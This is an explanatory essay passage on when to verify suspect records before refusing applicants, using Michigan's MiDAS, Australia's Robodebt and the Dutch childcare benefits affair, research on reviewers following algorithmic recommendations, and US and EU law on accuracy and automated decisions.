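Let q be the chance that the record is false, L the loss from accepting a false record, and R the combined loss to both sides from refusing an honest person. Without a check, the better of approving and refusing costs the smaller of q × L and (1 − q) × R. A check is worth making if:

smaller of [q × L, (1 − q) × R] − cost of the mistakes that remain > price of the check + cost of the delay

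For a flagged loan, q × L is $462 and (1 − q) × R is $762, so the expected loss without another source is the smaller amount, $462. Asking for another source cuts the average loss from mistakes to $84. This saves about $377, far more than the $41 cost of the request and the delay.

With these figures, the check is worth making whenever the chance of falsification is between about 3% and 72%. The chance is 1% for an average record and about 0.1% for an unflagged one, which is too low to justify a check. The detector is therefore useful for choosing whom to check, but a flag is a poor reason to refuse anyone. A lender may still want to check some unflagged records at random, to deter lying and to learn how common it is.

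Asking for another source would be no better than approving everyone if the resulting delay cost each honest applicant more than about $420. A borrower may lose little by waiting a week, but a benefit claimant may miss a rent payment. A benefits agency can avoid much of the cost of delay by paying the claimant while it checks, risking at most a few weeks' payments.

Three governments automated the step from suspicion to accusation, and all three ended up paying compensation.

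### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan let software decide most cases of suspected unemployment fraud. The system, MiDAS, compared what claimants said they had earned each week with what employers reported each quarter. Five claimants alleged that MiDAS spread a person's quarterly income evenly over the quarter, whether or not the person had worked every week, according to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's summary of their complaint in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*.

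Suppose a claimant earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, lost the job, and truthfully reported no income for the other eight. Averaging the wages over all 13 weeks gives $500 a week, which makes the eight truthful reports look false.

MiDAS then sent a questionnaire to the claimant's online account. Some claimants no longer used those accounts, because the system was searching claims up to six years old. According to the complaint, anyone who didn't reply within ten days was found guilty of fraud by default. A later appeal ruling, summarised in Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), describes the same rule. Failing to reply is evidence of fraud only if liars are less likely to reply than honest people, and claimants who never saw the questionnaire couldn't reply whether or not they had lied.

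Accused claimants had to repay the benefits in question and pay a penalty of four times that amount. One of the five claimants, Khadija Cole, said she first heard of the accusation a year after receiving benefits, in a letter demanding a $29,000 penalty.

Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the system had flagged 53,633 cases, and that the state had found 93% of those it had reviewed by then to be wrong. The state ultimately reversed about 70% of the 62,784 findings it reviewed, none of which had been appealed, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). It reversed 85% of the 40,195 that the computer had decided alone and 44% of the 22,589 that an investigator had also handled.

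A reversed fraud finding didn't always mean that the claimant had been entitled to the money. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency said that in most of these cases it had overpaid people who had not meant to defraud it. Its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributed 72% of the first 6,872 reversals among cases that staff had handled to averaged wages. Another 15%, about 1,000 findings, were reversed after the agency reached the claimant and learned something new, so calling claimants before accusing them might have prevented those findings.

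In the review, the agency also reversed a finding based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, and employers often didn't. This probably benefited a few guilty people, but under the old rule a missing breakdown had counted against the claimant, who had no power to make the employer produce it.

Michigan stopped automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and later banned findings based only on computer-identified discrepancies. It set out to refund more than $20.8 million. The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) notes that many people spent their refunds on legal fees from fighting the accusation.

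Compensation for other harm took much longer. In July 2022, Michigan's Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that people could claim damages for violations of their constitutional rights (Bloomberg Law, *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings*, 2022). A $20 million settlement followed that October. According to the State of Michigan (2022), an earlier ruling had excluded everyone from whom the state had first collected money before 9 March 2015.

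### Australia's Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from about July 2015 to November 2019, repeated the averaging mistake with a whole year's income. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how it worked. The government took a person's annual income from the tax office, divided it by the 26 fortnights in a year, and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the government asked the person to show that they had not under-reported. If they couldn't, it demanded repayment of the difference in benefits.

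If someone earned A$20,800 in six months of work, then claimed benefits for the other six, dividing the annual total by 26 would make it look as though they hid A$800 a fortnight while on benefits. The division creates this conflict, because the tax office has the right annual total and the person reported their income correctly every fortnight.

The government had a better method before Robodebt. Officers examined about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, according to a passage from the Royal Commission into the scheme, reproduced by the law blog barnoldlaw (2023). They contacted the recipient and, if that didn't settle the matter, required the employer to give details of the pay. Under Robodebt, the government treated the tax data as sufficient on its own. This saved it the cost of checking but shifted the work to recipients, who might have to find payslips from as far back as 2010.

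The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia* (2026) puts the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It continued even though tribunals repeatedly rejected income averaging as proof of a debt and its own lawyers had raised doubts in 2014.

Outside oversight also failed. In April 2017 the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded that the scheme was operating lawfully. In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation, and that another had misled colleagues who were preparing the original proposal for ministers. The commission cleared four other people, including the former minister Scott Morrison. An investigator who relies on an agency's account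 of itself runs much the same risk as a lender who relies on a payslip supplied by the applicant.

The government stopped using averaging as the sole proof of a debt after its Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that this was unlawful. It cancelled the debts and promised to repay the money. It paid A$112 million in a 2021 settlement and agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million more in another, which the Federal Court approved in June 2026. Under the later settlement, people who had money taken can choose a fixed A$1,750 or an individual assessment of their losses. It also covers people who became mentally ill after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt materially contributed to that death. The government had expected the package containing Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

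The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that people affected by automated decisions have a clear way to seek review, and that agencies explain the process in plain language and let independent experts examine their rules. It also recommended that staff not pursue a debt while someone is disputing it, unless a law expressly allows them to. This last rule would have helped most directly, since many recipients were paying off debts that they might have overturned.

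### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority drew the wrong conclusion from missing paperwork. It paid parents a childcare benefit in advance and checked their entitlement later. For years it could reclaim a whole year's benefit if a parent failed to document part of the cost. When it suspected a childcare agency of fraud, it also stopped payments to parents who used that agency. In 2020 the country's data protection authority found that a model for selecting applications to check had used whether the applicant was a Dutch national as a risk indicator. A missing receipt, a suspect agency and foreign nationality are all weak evidence that a particular parent lied. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

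The Dutch remedy had cost about €6.9 billion by the end of 2025, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of answers to the lower house of parliament. About €1.7 billion of that was basic compensation, and the rest went on things such as clearing debts, further damages, schemes for children and running the operation. By the same date, 69,577 people had applied and the state had recognised 43,753 parents as wronged, according to the finance ministry's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). Each of those parents gets at least €30,000, and the average award was €40,418.

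The state had the same problem deciding which parents had been wronged as it had deciding which had lied. It first ran a quick test, and parents who passed could get €30,000 straight away. A case handler then carried out a full review, looking at each year in more detail and hearing the parent's own account. Through full reviews, the state recognised 14,805 wronged parents whom the quick test had missed, about a third of all those it recognised. By a rough calculation from the ministry's figures, that was 43% of the parents who failed the quick test and went on to a full review. A further 5,286 gave up after failing the quick test. They may have had weaker cases on average, but some of them were probably wronged too.

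The compensation office's thoroughness made it slow. Courts ordered it 17,937 times to decide by a set deadline, and it missed 14,083 of those deadlines. The generous minimum may also have led the scheme to overcompensate some people, according to press reports mentioned in a 2026 letter to parliament in Officiële Bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's official publications.

### Do human reviewers correct a model or follow it?

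All three governments responded by giving people a larger role. This helps only if reviewers think for themselves. In an experiment by Wilson and colleagues (2025), 528 people chose between job candidates using simulated AI recommendations. *BiasLab* (2026), a study of bias in language models, reports that when the AI favoured one race, people picked the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time. Without AI recommendations, people chose candidates of each race at equal rates.

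The 90% figure comes from the worst condition, and the favoured and unfavoured candidates were equally qualified, so participants could not tell from the files that following the AI was a mistake. But a reviewer who sees only a plausible falsified record is in a similar position.

Reviewers do better when they have information that the model lacks. Staff at a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate, and for a time a software fault made some of the scores wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong. The staff could draw on the caller's account and on other records, so they had some basis for disagreeing.

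Michigan reversed 85% of the findings its computer system made alone and 44% of those that investigators had handled. This is weak evidence that investigators halved the error rate, because the system selected which cases to send them and might have sent the more serious ones. Even if investigators were responsible for the whole difference, they still let through thousands of findings that the state later withdrew. The claimants in the Michigan lawsuit also alleged that staff who took over after August 2015 exercised no more discretion than the software.

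People can also overrule good recommendations by mistake. Roy and colleagues cite research in which employers' exceptions to hiring test results were associated with shorter stays in the job. So an organisation can't judge its reviewers by how often they disagree with the model. It would learn more by mixing in files whose correct answers it already knows and counting how often reviewers get them right.

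If each of the 5,850 flagged files took 15 minutes, one person would need about 37 full working weeks to review them. Since 85% of the people flagged are honest, a tired reviewer who cleared every file unread would be right 85% of the time. A reviewer whose manager expected to see fraud might instead uphold every flag. Having reviewers write down their own view before they see the model's output would probably help with both habits, and a second source would give them something to base that view on.

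People seem to prefer human decisions. Bosri and colleagues surveyed 777 Americans about health insurance, hiring, prison sentences and mortgages, and found a significant preference for human over automated decisions in three of the four settings. Participants valued human judgement and attention to context, and some saw a manipulated result as inaccurate. These preferences are a reason to offer a human hearing, but they don't show that a human would be more accurate.

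### What the law requires

The US Fair Credit Reporting Act requires credit bureaus to follow reasonable procedures to ensure the "maximum possible accuracy" of their reports. If someone disputes an entry, the bureau must investigate free of charge, usually within 30 days, and must correct or delete anything it finds inaccurate or cannot verify. The requirement to delete unverified entries is the reverse of the rule in Michigan's system.

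A lender that refuses someone because of a bureau's report must tell them so and name the bureau. An employer must send the applicant a copy of the report before rejecting them because of it, so the applicant can point out mistakes. These duties don't apply when a lender privately doubts a payslip the applicant uploaded.

In credit, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act partly governs how a lender can respond to a suspect record. A lender must normally give its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application, and a refused applicant is entitled to the specific main reasons. Saying that the score was too low isn't enough. The official sample form lists "unable to verify income" separately from income that is too low for the loan, and an honest applicant can fix the first problem by finding another document. The rules also let a lender tell an applicant that the application is incomplete,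 say what is missing and set a reasonable deadline, so a lender can lawfully respond to a flag by asking for another source.

The US Constitution requires fair procedure in decisions about benefits. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a state must offer people on welfare a hearing before it stops their payments. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the court allowed the government to stop disability benefits first and hold the full hearing afterwards. It weighed what the person stood to lose, the risk of a mistake, how much extra safeguards would reduce that risk, and what they would cost the government. This test is close to the rule for deciding whether a further check is worthwhile, and it explicitly includes the person's loss.

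In the European Union, the AI Act classes systems that screen job applicants, judge creditworthiness or decide on public benefits as high-risk. Article 15 requires such systems to be accurate and robust, and to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to change their outputs by exploiting weaknesses, including through poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. Another article requires that the people overseeing a system be able to stay alert to the tendency to rely on it too much. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for these uses.

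Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts to exploit their vulnerabilities. This fits a hidden instruction in a résumé better than a false income, which exploits no weakness in the model. The Act excludes systems for detecting financial fraud from its high-risk category for credit. A lender's scoring model is therefore high-risk, but a system that flags suspicious payslips may not be, even though its mistakes can also lead the lender to refuse a loan.

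The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already covers both the accuracy of personal data and automated decisions. Organisations must keep personal data accurate and correct it on request. Someone who contests the accuracy of their data can, with some exceptions, have its use restricted while the organisation checks it. Article 22 generally bars decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects. Where a contract, a law or the person's explicit consent permits such a decision, the person must still have safeguards. For contracts and consent, these include the right to human intervention and to contest the result.

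A decision may still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts solely automated decisions, even if a person signs off on it as a formality. In a 2023 case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. The same reasoning could apply to a fraud flag that reviewers nearly always follow. The UK has since loosened its version of the rule, but people there can still contest a significant automated decision and ask for human review.

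### Refuse until proved, or pay first?

Some people would withhold the money until the applicant has proved the record is genuine. Their best argument is that agencies rarely recover money paid to fraudsters. The US Government Accountability Office estimated in 2023 that fraud took $100 billion to $135 billion, or 11% to 15%, of the unemployment benefits paid during the pandemic. If a similar share of claims was false, most of a detector's flags would have been correct, and pausing the flagged claims would have been reasonable.

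Michigan's experience supports both sides of this argument. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, which had run MiDAS, faced pandemic fraud a few years after apologising for false accusations. Its *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed* (2023) reports charges against 162 people, 90 convictions and more than $90 million recovered. Supporters of strict checks can fairly say that the agency needed them.

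Explaining a suspicion can teach forgers what to fix, but an organisation can limit this risk by naming the record it doubts without describing how the detector works. If a lender says that its payroll feed shows a lower wage than the applicant stated, an honest applicant can respond, while a forger learns only that the lender has a payroll feed, which many lenders disclose.

Others would pay first and check later, especially when the money is for food or rent. An agency with millions of claimants can absorb a few weeks of wrong payments, but a family may not get by for that long without any. The agency can also slowly recover an overpayment by deducting it from later benefits, while a claimant who has lost a home because of a false suspicion can't get it back by winning the appeal.

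But Robodebt and the Dutch system also paid first and checked later. The trouble was that they checked so late that people no longer had the documents, and they put the burden of proof on those people. Paying first is only kinder if the agency must check soon, while the evidence still exists, and prove the debt before collecting it.

The choice should mostly depend on which mistake is easier to undo. An agency that doubts the earnings of an existing claimant can keep paying while it asks the employer, since it knows who the person is and can adjust later payments. It has more reason to wait when a new claim comes from an identity it has never seen, because a fraudster could disappear with the first payment. It could still offer a small emergency payment to someone who turns up in person. An employer that doubts a degree on a résumé can still interview the applicant and make any job offer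 conditional on verifying the degree.

A loan is harder to reverse, so the lender in the example has good reason to hold it back when the applicant claims $4,200 a month and the payroll feed lists $3,100. The lender should tell the applicant about the lower figure, ask whether they have a second job, and offer to get the deposit records directly from the bank. It should also give a date by which it will decide, because an open-ended request for evidence could become a refusal without an explanation.
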